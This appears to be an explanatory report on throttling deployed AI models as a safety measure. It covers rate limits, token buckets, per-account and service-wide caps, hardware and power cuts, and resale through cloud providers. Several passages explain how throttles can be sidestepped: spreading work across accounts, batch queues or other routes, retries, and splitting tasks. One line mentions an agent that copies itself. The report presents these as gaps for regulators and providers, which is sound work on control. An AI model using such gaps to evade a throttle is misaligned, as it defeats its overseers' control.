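# Throttling deployed AI models as a required safety measure

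## How a deployed model is run and where it can be slowed

Throttling a deployed AI model means reducing its speed, workload or set of users while keeping it in service. A provider, the company that runs a model and offers it to others, can do this in three main ways. It can lower the inference rate, which is how much the model processes per unit of time. It can restrict user access by limiting which people, accounts or organisations may use the model and how much. It can also cut the compute allocation, which is the share of computing hardware assigned to the model.

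Providers already do these things every day to control costs and keep their services from failing. Using the same methods for safety is newer, and so is requiring them by law, as in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that lists all three. Following a single request through the system is the easiest way to see what such a law would act on.

### The path of a request

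When a person types a question into a chatbot, or a company's software sends one automatically, the text goes to the provider's gateway, the software that receives incoming requests. The gateway checks which account sent the request, whether that account may use the model, and how much it has used recently. If the account is over its limit, the gateway returns an error message instead of an answer, usually with the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

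The gateway counts requests and tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. According to Anthropic's public documentation, *Rate limits*, a business on the lowest standard tier may send its model Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute. Those requests may contain up to 500,000 tokens in total, and the model may write up to 100,000 tokens in reply.

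Behind the gateway, a large service runs many copies of the same model. Each copy runs on its own group of accelerators, chips built for the heavy arithmetic AI models need. The chips hold its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages between the gateway and these copies. Admission control decides whether to let a request in, based on how busy the system is. A router then picks one of the copies, and the request joins that copy's queue.

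When a request's turn comes, the chips read the whole prompt at once, then write the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires a full pass through the model, and *GAUSS* (2026) explains that this pass re-reads the entire model from memory. Processing one request at a time would waste the chips' capacity, so they process many together and add one token to each answer per pass. Between passes, finished requests leave the group and waiting ones take their places. The user sees the tokens appear as text on the screen.

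Because unrelated customers share a chip, one customer's load affects another's speed. Every request in progress also takes up memory, and long requests take up a lot. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one request of about 64,000 tokens uses 10 gigabytes of memory on Hy3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. When memory runs out, the system removes some requests from the chip and later has to redo or reload part of their work.

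How long a request waits depends on how busy the system is, and the relation is far from a straight line. Zou and colleagues start from a textbook model of a queue. If requests arrive at rate λ and one copy of the model completes them at rate μ, the copy is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average wait W before service is

W = (1/μ) × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here 1/μ is the average time needed to serve one request. When a copy is busy half the time, each request waits one such period on average. At 90% the wait is nine periods, and at 95% it is nineteen. Real systems serve requests in groups, so the exact figures differ, but waits still rise steeply as a copy nears full use. Taking away hardware therefore has little effect on a quiet service, but taking the same amount from a busy one can make it nearly unusable. A limit at the gateway instead turns some requests away and leaves the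 rest running at normal speed or a little faster.

| Point on the path | What a limit there controls | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own settings | Spending and traffic of each team or project | The business customer, below the provider's ceiling |
| Gateway | Which accounts get in, and their requests and tokens per minute | The company running the service |
| Admission control and queue | Which requests wait, or fail, when the system is busy | The company running the service |
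| Accelerators | Number of copies of the model, and so the total output | The company running the service, within what the owner of the chips supplies |

Much of this equipment already sorts traffic by importance. Guhathakurta and colleagues studied llm-d, a widely used open-source system for running models across many machines. By default, it admits every request until the machines are full and only then starts refusing low-priority ones, by which point the queues are long and urgent requests are delayed too. The researchers designed a policy that refuses low-priority requests earlier, which cut the 90th-percentile wait for a first token by up to 82% for critical requests. Their aim was reliability, but an order to slow a model while sparing hospitals would need much the same ability to tell kinds of traffic apart.

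Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed four large vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud arm) and found that all of them use rate limits in production, for billing, abuse prevention and sharing out capacity. The basic tool therefore exists, but the limits are mostly set for commercial reasons. Anthropic says its limits are there "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". It gives many new organisations low limits to guard against fraud, then raises them automatically as they build up a history of use. Its largest customers negotiate their own limits. A safety throttle might have to do the reverse and restrict the heaviest users most.

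### Why agents strain these limits

Limits on requests are easiest to understand when a person types, reads the answer and types again. An agent, by contrast, is a model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many steps towards a goal with little human input. A user might give an agent one instruction, such as to fix a fault in a program. The agent's software then requests a first step from the model, carries it out (by opening a file or running a test, for example), adds the result to its record and requests the next step. Each pass through the loop sends a new request to the gateway.

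The model keeps no memory between requests, as Zou and colleagues point out, so the software has to resend the whole record each time. Each request contains the previous one, plus the model's last reply, the output of any tools and anything the user has added since.

Suppose the record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with every step. By the 20th request it is 43,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 480,000 tokens in total. Whether a token limit would catch this depends on which tokens the provider counts. For most purposes, Anthropic doesn't count input that its system can reuse from a stored copy of an earlier request, so its count for the same task could be as low as 43,000. In the Tencent traffic that Zou and colleagues studied, 80.6% of agent requests reused at least 90% of their text, so the difference is large in practice. A rule that capped "tokens" without defining them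 could be ten times stricter at one company than at another.

In the same traffic, the median gap between requests in a task was 20.8 seconds, and 90% of gaps were under about two minutes. An agent working at the median pace would send about 170 requests an hour. A cap of 60 an hour would hardly affect most people typing their own requests, but it would stop that agent after about 21 minutes, quite possibly in the middle of a task.

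Caps for whole organisations have the opposite weakness. At the same pace, a cap of 4,000 requests a minute allows nearly 1,400 agents to work at once. The token limits would probably be reached sooner, but a cap that high still doesn't slow a single agent that has gone wrong. Counting requests also doesn't distinguish a step that reads a file from one that deletes it.

A few existing limits suit agents better. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* documents one in a version of the company's service sold through Amazon's cloud. An agent that Anthropic hosts there can run for at most six hours without user input before its session has to prove its identity again. The same agents on Anthropic's own platform have no such limit. The rule concerns credentials, not danger, and a customer's script could presumably supply the missing input. But time without human input is still a sensible thing to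 measure in an agent, though it would mean nothing for someone typing.

### Who can slow which model

Often one company runs the whole path, as assumed so far. The developer that trained the model also serves it, so it controls the gateway, the queue and the number of copies, and can throttle in all three ways. If it rents its chips from a cloud company, that company has some control over the hardware, but the developer keeps day-to-day control.

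Control over throttling can change when another company sells the same model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered customers Claude Fable 5 by two routes when the model came out in June 2026 (AWS, 2026). In one, Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic runs the model. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* confirms that Anthropic sets the limits directly, so for throttling purposes this is still a model served by its developer.

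The other route, Amazon Bedrock, is a true resale, in which AWS runs the model itself. AWS's *Data protection* says that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS staff operate and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model, and that AWS enforces the limits on requests. Anthropic still has a say in how high some of the limits go. A customer starts with 2 million input tokens a minute and can ask for up to 5 million, but needs Anthropic's approval to go higher. To slow a customer who is already within the limit, Anthropic would need AWS to act.

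When a developer decides to suspend a model, a cloud provider may have to carry out part of that decision. In June 2026, within days of the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. LBC (2026), a British broadcaster, reported that AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

Resale also separates the power to slow a model from knowledge of how people use it. AWS generally does not let model developers see Bedrock customers' prompts or the model's responses. But AWS now makes access to certain models conditional on sharing that data with the developer. The developer could then spot misuse in traffic that only AWS can throttle.

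Customers can use several routes at once. Claude Platform on AWS has its own pool of hardware, separate from those of Bedrock and Anthropic's direct service, and Anthropic tells customers that they can switch from one to another if one fails. This makes service more reliable, but it also means that a throttle on one route may push the work onto another unless the companies act together.

The third situation is a model whose weights anyone can download. When users run it on their own machines, their requests don't pass through a gateway that the developer controls. Ansari notes that a model running on a private computer has no shared monitoring, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, call restrictions on open models "largely unenforceable". The developer can stop offering the file, but it cannot slow the copies that people already have. A company that hosts the model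 for others can still throttle its own service, and a cloud company can limit the chips it rents out, but neither can do much about a user who owns enough hardware to run the model.

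## Inference rate: limiting requests, tokens and actions

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "the inference rate" first among the things a company might have to throttle. The bill defines nine terms, but inference rate isn't one of them. The phrase can refer to at least six quantities, and a company could cut one by 90% while barely changing the others.

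### Six things to count

Requests per minute are the easiest to count, but they don't reflect how large each request is. According to OpenAI's public reference page for GPT-6 Astra, one request to the model can contain up to 922,000 input tokens. A customer limited only to 60 requests a minute could therefore send about 55 million tokens in that minute. OpenAI advises customers who run into a request limit to put several tasks into each request.

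A cap on tokens can still allow many short requests. An allowance of 150,000 tokens a minute permits 1,500 requests of 100 tokens, each of which could produce a command to another system. Some token limits also count only part of the traffic. Anthropic caps input and output separately, but Google's tokens-per-minute limit counts only input, so a short prompt that produces a very long answer uses little of it.

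The speed of a single conversation is another separate quantity. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a paid option that runs the same model with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Limits for a whole organisation barely affect this speed. For example, a conversation that produces 100 tokens a second uses 6,000 a minute, so it would still run at full speed if Anthropic cut its lowest standard allowance of 100,000 output tokens a minute by 90%, to 10,000.

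The average number of requests in progress at once equals the number that start per minute multiplied by their average length in minutes. At 60 requests a minute, about one is in progress at a time if each takes a second, and about 600 if each takes ten minutes. Microsoft lists a separate limit on concurrent requests, alongside limits on requests and tokens per minute.

For agents, the most informative measure may be tool actions per hour, such as files changed, messages sent and payments made. *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services*, from the data company Databricks, describes how customers can cap requests per minute, but not tokens, for services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Counting actions is still a rough measure, since a single action may run a script that deletes a thousand files.

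| A cap on | Leaves free |
|---|---|
| Requests per minute | The length of each request and answer |
| Input tokens per minute | The length of answers, and the number of short requests |
| Output tokens per minute | How much the model reads, and the number of short commands |
| Tokens per second in one conversation | The number of conversations |
| Simultaneous sessions | The speed of each session, and how many follow one another |
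| Tool actions per hour | The effect of each action, and anything harmful in the text itself |

Providers close some of these gaps by setting several limits and enforcing whichever the customer reaches first. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft also sets the request limit in proportion to the token limit, so lowering one lowers the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic can count the same request differently against a customer's token allowance. OpenAI counts the larger of the customer's maximum answer length and its own estimate of the tokens in the request. For output, Anthropic counts only the tokens the model writes. If a customer allows an answer of up to 100,000 tokens and the model writes 500, the request uses at least 100,000 tokens of the allowance at OpenAI and 500 output tokens at Anthropic.

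### The token bucket

Once a provider has chosen what to count, it needs a way to enforce the limit. Anthropic uses the token bucket, an algorithm that network engineers developed for data traffic. Shenker and Wroclawski (1997) specified one for the internet in *General Characterization Parameters*. The name is confusing here because the "tokens" in the bucket are permits, each of which could stand for a token of text, a request or a tool action.

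*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, sets out the procedure:

1. The bucket holds at most b permits, and it starts full.
2. New permits arrive at a steady rate of r per second. When the bucket is full, extra permits are lost.
3. A request of size S needs S permits. If the bucket holds that many, the system removes them and lets the request through.
4. If the bucket holds too few, the system refuses the request, makes it wait, or lets it through with a lower priority.

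Users can therefore send work at irregular moments, as people do, while their long-run average stays at r. It also gives a firm upper limit. In a period of t seconds, a user can spend the permits that were in the bucket at the start, at most b, plus those that arrived during the period, at most rt. So

units passed in time t ≤ b + rt

With a burst allowance of b = 10,000 units and a refill rate of r = 100 units per second, at most 10,000 + 100 × 3,600 = 370,000 units can pass in an hour. If an order cuts r by 90%, to 10 per second, but does not cover b, the hourly maximum falls to 46,000, which is 12.4% of the original rather than 10%. The difference is much larger over shorter periods.

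| Time since the cut | Maximum at r = 100 | Maximum at r = 10 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11,000 | 10,100 | 91.8% |
| 1 minute | 16,000 | 10,600 | 66.3% |
| 1 hour | 370,000 | 46,000 | 12.4% |
| 1 day | 8,650,000 | 874,000 | 10.1% |

A "90% cut" hardly affects a user with a full bucket for the first ten seconds. A user who was already using their full allowance has an almost empty bucket and gets little more than 36,000 units in the first hour. The burst allowance favours accounts that were mostly idle when the order came, including any that an attacker was holding in reserve.

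Cutting b as well would fix this. With b = 1,000 and r = 10, the hourly maximum is 37,000, exactly a tenth of the original. But a smaller b also limits how long any one request can be, because a request has to fit in the bucket. In the earlier example, the agent's record starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step. If the provider counts the whole record, the fourth request needs 11,000 permits, so a strict bucket of 10,000 will never allow it, however long the agent waits.

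If the provider counts only new text, a 20-step task needs 43,000 permits. At the median pace of one request every 20.8 seconds, the agent uses about 96 permits a second after its first request. At r = 100, it never has to wait and sends its last request in under seven minutes. At r = 10, the task takes 55 minutes. Most people probably picture a slowdown like this when they hear that a regulator has throttled a model.

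Engineers can control bursts without shrinking the bucket by adding a second limit on short-term speed. Shenker and Wroclawski's specification includes a peak rate for this purpose. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which has a similar effect. Limits that reset at a fixed time control bursts less tightly. Google's daily request quota resets at midnight Pacific time, so a customer could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

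Some providers also limit how fast usage can grow. Anthropic's "ramp limit" lets an organisation go only one step above its recent peak each minute, even when it is well below its normal limits. OpenAI tells customers whose traffic has reached a million input tokens a minute to raise it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which still allows a fivefold increase in an hour. These limits are meant to protect the service from sudden load, but they would also slow an agent that had just started making hundreds of copies of itself.

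Real systems don't always follow the formula exactly. Databricks records usage only after it sends a response, so requests that arrive together can all pass before it counts any of them. Its servers also enforce the limit independently. Short bursts can therefore exceed the cap, although the average settles at the right level over time. A rule that treated every brief excess as a violation would flag systems that are working as designed.

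### What large providers allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish limits for their leading models. OpenAI gives a single figure for tokens.

| Provider and model | Customer tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Lowest standard | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
| | Middle | 10,000 | 1,500,000 in, 300,000 out |
| | Highest standard | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out |
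| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| | Launch | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| | Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |

Google shows customers their own limits inside their accounts, but it publishes its spending caps, which are $10 in any ten minutes for the lowest paid tier and $200 for the two tiers above it. Spending is a convenient measure because it combines input, output and choice of model in one number, but a price cut would let customers use more under the same cap.

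In practice, token limits usually matter more than request limits. A customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier who used all 4,000 requests could send an average of only 125 input tokens per request. For the 20-step agent task above, the input limit would allow about 80 agents to work at once if only new text counted, or about seven if all input text counted. Both numbers are far lower than the request limit alone would allow.

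All these numbers are upper limits, and many customers stay far below them. A company that uses 5% of its allowance won't notice a 90% cut. Ansari argues that changing quotas "changes the deployable inference budget without requiring new infrastructure". That is true of permitted use, but actual use falls only if customers were using more than the new quota allows. An order meant to reduce what a model does would have to set the cut relative to recent use rather than the published limit.

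The published limits are also an unstable baseline. Ansari's survey, dated September 2026, lists 50 requests a minute for Anthropic's lowest tier. The lowest standard tier now allows between 1,000 and 4,000, depending on the model. Anthropic has reorganised its tiers and starts some new customers below the standard limits, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, half of "the normal limit" could be a very different rate a few months later.

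The limits in the table cover only one way of sending work. All three companies also accept batches, which are large sets of requests that customers don't need answered immediately, and set separate limits for them. On OpenAI's highest tier, a customer can have 15 billion input tokens waiting in GPT-6 Astra's batch queue, more than the ordinary token limit would admit in six hours. Anthropic's fast mode also has a separate limit. If a throttle covered only ordinary requests, a customer could move the same work to another queue at the same company.

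### Refusing, queueing and pacing

When a customer exceeds a cap, the provider can refuse the excess requests, hold them until there is room, or accept them and deliver the answers slowly.

Refusal is the usual choice. The gateway returns error code 429, the standard web code for too many requests. OpenAI uses a different code, 503, when the model is overloaded through no fault of the customer. That distinction would be useful in a safety throttle, since a hospital's engineers would want to know whether to reduce their traffic, wait for a fault to clear or call the company. Refusal saves the most computing power because the request never reaches the chips.

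But software usually tries again after a refusal. The code libraries that OpenAI and Anthropic supply to customers do this automatically for some failed requests. Anthropic's library retries up to twice by default when a fast-mode request exceeds its limit. OpenAI recommends "exponential backoff", in which each wait is longer than the last (for example, one second, two, then four), plus a small random delay so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment.

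Badly written retry code can undermine a rate limit by multiplying requests. If three layers of a customer's software each try three times, one task can produce 27 requests. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending may keep itself blocked. A provider that has just throttled a model should therefore expect incoming traffic to rise at first, even as completed work falls.

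Queueing spares customers an error and works well for short surges, but under a lasting cut the queue keeps growing. Suppose 100 units of work arrive each second and the cap lets through 10. After an hour, 324,000 units are waiting, and a new arrival will wait nine hours. Most programs will have timed out long before then, and some will have sent the same work again. The provider also has to store the queue and decide what to do with it when the emergency ends. If some of the requests were dangerous, releasing the queue would carry them out late instead of preventing them.

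Pacing changes the user's experience the least, since the answer starts at the normal time and then appears more slowly. A provider can generate text at full speed and hold it back at the gateway, but this saves no computing power. Or it can make the model generate text more slowly, but then each request takes up memory for longer. At a tenth of the speed, with the same rate of requests, ten times as many answers would be in progress at once.

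Pacing is also a poor way to slow an agent's actions, because the delay depends on the length of the output and not on its effect. At five tokens a second, a 2,700-token report takes nine minutes to write, while a 20-token command to delete a database takes four seconds. A minimum gap between an agent's actions would slow both kinds of work, but the provider can enforce it directly only where it runs the agent or its tools. If the agent runs on a customer's machine, the provider can delay the model's next reply but not the actions that an earlier reply requested.

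### When the cap stops an agent halfway

The gateway checks each request separately, so it usually refuses an agent's request between two steps of a task, and the steps already completed are not undone. An agent moving 10,000 customer records to a new database might stop after 6,000, leaving the company with two incomplete databases and perhaps no note of where the work ended.

When a rate limit blocks a request, the agent's software receives an error and does what its programmer specified. The model isn't running, so it has no part in this. The software may wait and continue, which only delays the task. It may give up, as OpenAI's example programs do after at most six attempts. Several of those programs also return an error to the caller if the server specifies a wait of more than a minute. The software may also switch to another speed or model. Anthropic publishes sample code that catches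 a fast-mode rate-limit error and resends the request at standard speed, and a programmer could use the same approach to send it to another company's model.

A request refused before the model starts is fairly safe to retry, because the model has produced nothing. Retrying is riskier when an answer is interrupted partway through. OpenAI warns developers not to resend a request automatically once their software has used part of the output. If that part contained an instruction to make a payment, a retry could repeat the payment.

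For these reasons a provider might prefer to limit new tasks and let running ones finish. Anthropic already has a separate limit of 300 requests a minute for creating hosted agents, their sessions and the environments they work in. Lowering a limit like that would avoid many half-finished jobs, but it would be the wrong choice if the danger came from an agent already running.

### Caps per account and caps on the whole service

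A cap also has to define whose usage the provider adds together. OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for projects within them, not for individual users. Google sets them per project, so creating more access keys within a project doesn't raise the limit. Databricks lets customers set limits for a person, a group that shares one allowance, or a whole service.

Whether a cap applies to each account or to all accounts together can matter more than its size. With the reduced cap of b = 10,000 and r = 10, one account can process 46,000 units an hour. 700 accounts with that cap can together process 32.2 million, or 87 times what a single account could process before the cut. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the general rule that N senders, each with a bucket of size b and a refill rate of r, can together behave like one sender with a bucket of Nb and a rate of Nr. Here, the 700 accounts could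 together use 7 million units in a burst in the first moments.

A per-account cap limits what each customer can do but not the model's total output, which can grow with every new account. If the number of accounts rose about eightfold, the total they could process under the reduced cap would match what the original 700 could process before the reduction. This is true whether those 700 accounts belong to 700 businesses or to one person using false identities, which is a question about user access.

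A service-wide cap applies to all accounts combined, so the total allowance stays at 46,000 units an hour however many accounts there are. Divided among 700 accounts, that averages about 66 units each, though some may get more than others. When traffic exceeds a service-wide limit at Databricks, the system blocks all requests, including those from users below their personal limits. One heavy user could use up the allowance and shut out everyone else, and a hostile user might do so on purpose.

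Combining a per-account cap with a service-wide cap avoids most of the problems of using either alone. The per-account cap keeps one customer from using all the capacity, and the service-wide cap limits total use even as the number of customers grows. Total use cannot exceed the service-wide cap or the per-account cap multiplied by the number of accounts, whichever is lower. For a regulator worried about the model itself rather than particular users, the service-wide cap is the important one. None of the ordinary limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish is service-wide.

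### One fast agent or many slow ones

Even a service-wide cap can allow very different situations. For example, under a cap of 600 agent steps an hour, one agent could take all 600 steps, or 100 agents could take six each. Which arrangement is more capable depends on whether the steps have to be done in sequence.

An agent that takes 600 steps an hour can finish a 300-step job in half an hour. If 100 agents take 6 steps an hour each, and every step depends on the result of the last, the same job takes 50 hours because the agents can't divide the work. Trying 600 stolen passwords, one on each of 600 websites, takes an hour under either arrangement because the attempts don't depend on each other.

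In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, examines this distinction as it applies to research, not misuse. Trammell argues that adding AI researchers speeds up progress only to the extent that the work can be divided, done in parallel and recombined. Some experiments have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

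Limiting the speed of each conversation slows long chains of dependent steps, such as working through an unfamiliar network after a break-in. It does little against spam or password guessing, which depend on total volume. Trammell points out that copies of a model may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start from the same information and share code and records directly. As developers get better at splitting tasks among agents, more work can be done in parallel, so limits on the speed of each conversation will lose some of their effect.

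### When a cap amounts to a shutdown

A cap can be so low that nobody can use a model, even though it remains in service. Anthropic's monthly spending cap already has this effect on individual customers. Once a business on the lowest standard tier has spent $500, its requests fail until the next month or until it gets a higher limit, while other customers can still use the model.

A service-wide cap can be so tight that it no longer works as a throttle in practice. If the bucket is smaller than a typical request, almost no requests pass, whatever the hourly rate. If requests wait longer than customers' software allows, the software reports a failure, as it would in an outage. A cap of one request an hour per account would let someone ask a single question, but the 20-step agent task would take 19 hours.

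No single number separates throttling from an effective shutdown, because a cap that ruins one use may hardly affect another. A company that summarises documents overnight could tolerate a delay of several hours, but a customer-service line could not. A provider could test a proposed cap on a few typical tasks, recording how many finish and how long they take. If hardly any finish, customers need the same warning and backup arrangements as they would for a shutdown.

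## Compute allocation: limiting the hardware behind a model

"Compute allocation" can mean the hardware that serves one model, such as the chips that run a particular chatbot. It can also mean how a company divides all its computing power among serving customers, safety work and research carried out by AI. Cutting the hardware behind a deployed model makes that model do less, but it also frees chips. Unless a rule prevents it, the company can use those chips to train its next model, so a regulator who starts with one kind of allocation will soon have to deal with the other.

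### Fewer copies and smaller groups

The simplest way to reduce a model's computing capacity is to switch off some of its copies. If each copy can complete two requests a second, going from 50 copies to 30 lowers the service's capacity from 100 requests a second to 60. The router stops sending new requests to the copies that are about to close, and their chips are released once they finish their current answers. This method is less precise for a model with few copies, since a service with four can only reduce capacity in steps of 25%.

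A provider can also keep every copy running but lower the number of requests that each handles together. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, give formulas for the effect. They measured several open models and found that the time for one pass, in which each answer gains one token, rises in a straight line with the number of requests in the group:

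τ = t₀ + t₁b

Here b is the number of requests, t₀ is the fixed time that every pass takes, and t₁ is the time that each extra request adds. If an average request needs s passes, one copy completes

μ = b / (s × (t₀ + t₁b))

requests per second. The formula's estimates were within about 6% of the measured figures on average.

Suppose that t₀ is 20 milliseconds, t₁ is 0.2 milliseconds and a request needs 500 passes.

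| Requests handled together | Time per pass | Tokens per second in each conversation | Requests completed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 ms | 25 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 30 ms | 33 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 21 ms | 48 | 0.48 |

Halving the group of requests cuts capacity by a third, and each answer appears faster. To cut capacity by 90%, the provider has to process only about five requests at a time, and each conversation then runs almost twice as fast. Smaller groups therefore limit harms that depend on volume, such as spam, but they speed up a single agent once the system admits its requests. Removing copies of the model avoids this side effect if the remaining copies were already full.

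### Slower chips

Operators can also lower a chip's clock speed, or cap the electrical power it draws, with ordinary software commands. How much this slows a model depends on what the chip is doing. *PowerSlider* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested a coding model on Nvidia's A100 chips at a range of clock speeds. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, so it slows down almost in proportion to the clock. The speed of writing an answer depends mainly on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which the clock setting doesn't change. With groups of up to 128 requests, output barely fell until the clock dropped below 810 megahertz, or 57% of its maximum. With groups of 256 or more, it fell nearly in step with the clock. A 40% cut in clock speed could therefore reduce output by almost 40% for a service that handles requests in large groups, but have little effect on one that uses smaller groups.

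Power is an even looser measure of work, so an order that limited watts would slow the company with the best engineers least. Li and colleagues built a scheduler that divides a limited power supply among the stages of answering a request and among classes of customer. They counted only requests answered within the promised time as useful output. Under a heavy load of reasoning requests, a 30% power cut left 78.3% of useful output with their scheduler and 47.6% with the best of five alternatives. For models that don't reason at length before answering, the scheduler lost no useful output even with 60% less power.

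Operators can save some electricity without a new scheduler, and without turning anyone away, by packing the same requests onto fewer copies of a model. This works because a copy's power draw jumps when the first requests arrive and then climbs slowly. Patel and colleagues found that even an idle copy draws about 10–20% of its rated maximum power. Linking power use to particular requests is hard. None of the four vendors that Ansari surveyed reports energy use per request, and he rates such monitoring as speculative.

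### Less computation for each answer

According to Li and colleagues, many current models write out internal reasoning before the visible answer, often at 10 to 100 times the answer's length. A provider can shorten this reasoning. Ansari notes that Google already lets customers choose among four levels of thinking for its Gemini 3 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI count reasoning tokens separately.

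A compute limit counts as throttling if it delays answers without changing them. Running fewer copies of a model meets this test, but limiting the model's reasoning changes the answer, and on a hard problem no amount of waiting will restore the original one. Ansari points out that longer reasoning and repeated attempts draw additional capability out of the same trained model. A limit on computation per answer is therefore better classed as a capability restriction, meaning a measure that weakens something the model can do while leaving the rest in place.

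Customers can get around a limit on compute per answer, though. They can ask for part of the solution, paste it into a new request and continue from there, or ask the same question 50 times and keep the best answer. The limit does little to prevent either unless the provider also limits total compute across requests.

Limiting reasoning can even increase the amount of work a model does, which would help a spammer whose messages need little reasoning. In the formula for μ, the number of passes s is in the denominator, so a copy completes more requests when each one needs fewer passes. If a request has 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the number of passes from about 4,200 to about 200 (ignoring the prompt), and the same copy can complete about 21 times as many requests. It also frees memory. Li and colleagues calculate that on a model with 70 billion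 weights, 4,000 tokens of reasoning take up 1.3 gigabytes until the request ends, and a copy running on four chips is full at roughly 140 such requests.

A provider can also save computing by lowering numerical precision, which means storing each of the model's weights with fewer digits so that the chips move less data on each pass. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) proposes this as a way for data centres to use less power while still serving requests. Like a limit on reasoning, lower precision can make answers worse without delaying them.

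### What a hardware cut does to the queue

Suppose a service can complete 100 requests a second and receives 80. If the provider removes 40% of the model's copies, capacity falls to 60 requests a second and the backlog grows by 20 every second. After ten minutes the backlog is 12,000, and a new request has to wait 200 seconds. After an hour the backlog is 72,000 and the wait is 20 minutes.

As with a queue behind a rate limit, the delay grows for as long as the cut lasts. If programs stop waiting after a minute, every request that arrives more than three minutes into the cut will time out before its turn. Unless the system deletes abandoned requests, the chips will soon be working at full capacity on answers nobody is waiting for, which makes a 40% cut close to an outage. Even after capacity returns to 100, a backlog of 12,000 requests takes another ten minutes to clear.

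An admission rule turns the same cut into a steady slowdown. The gateway could admit 54 requests a second, which keeps the remaining copies 90% busy and the queue short, and immediately refuse the other 26. If it treats all requests alike, about a third fail, including some from hospitals. If it instead gives priority to urgent requests, and 20 of the 80 are urgent, it can admit all 20 and 34 of the other 60.

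Strict priorities can fail under a deep power cut. Li and colleagues compared two policies at several levels of power. The rigid one refused ordinary requests before urgent ones. At a 60% power reduction, it rejected all ordinary requests, and some urgent ones still missed their targets. The other policy allowed limited delays for some customers who would normally get fast answers, and it produced more useful output for both urgent and ordinary requests. Google already sells a similar service, Flex, whose customers pay less and accept longer, less predictable waits. Customers like these would be the easiest to slow in an emergency, but there's no reason to think they are the riskiest.

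In the example, removing 40% of the copies reduced completed work by only 25%, from 80 requests a second to 60, because the service had spare capacity. But like a service-wide cap, a hardware cut limits the model's total output even if a user opens many accounts.

### Data centres that cut power on request

The best evidence that operators can reduce computing without an outage comes from the electricity industry. Grid operators want large users to draw less power when supply is short, and several trials have tested whether AI data centres can do so. The trials were meant to help keep the grid stable, and none measured whether a model became less dangerous with less hardware.

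In May 2025, Emerald AI ran a trial on 256 chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The software sorted jobs into four classes, according to how much slowing their users would accept. Jobs in the strictest class, "Flex 0", could lose no performance, while the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. To save power, the software capped the chips' electricity use, paused jobs or gave jobs fewer chips.

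On two days of high demand, local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours and return to normal gradually. It met the target both times. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than the limit for its class.

Most of that flexibility came from jobs that could be delayed. Colangelo and colleagues slowed training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and batch work, but not real-time inference or other Flex 0 jobs. This is good evidence that a data centre can shift its power use, but weak evidence about throttling a chatbot.

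*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London that cut power faster and with less warning. Over five days, Britain's National Grid and a US research institute sent 22 requests for power changes, some with no notice, to a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one emergency test, and held cuts of between 10% and 40% for two to ten hours in others. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed. The work again consisted of training and batch jobs, and the cluster drew only 130 kilowatts, whereas some data centres draw hundreds of megawatts. Emerald AI staff led both papers, which tested the company's own software.

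Another experiment by Williams and colleagues did involve answering requests as they arrived. Two sites, in Virginia and Chicago, each ran the same open model on 80 chips, with traffic from a program that simulates users. The team capped the power of the Virginia chips for three hours. Virginia produced fewer tokens, and a load balancer detected the slowdown and moved requests to Chicago, where output rose by about as much as Virginia's fell. With some requests moved away, the average wait for an answer to start in Virginia rose by only about 30 milliseconds.

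That worked for the grid in Virginia, but it would have failed as a safety throttle because the model did about as much work as before, only somewhere else. An order to limit a model's hardware would have to cover every site that serves the model or could start serving it.

The simulation by Patel and colleagues raises a similar problem with smaller models. They modelled a data centre with 10,000 chips, using a week of traffic records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the grid needed the data centre to use less power, the system used a small model for requests that either a small or a large model could answer. This cut power use by up to 16% without dropping or postponing any requests.

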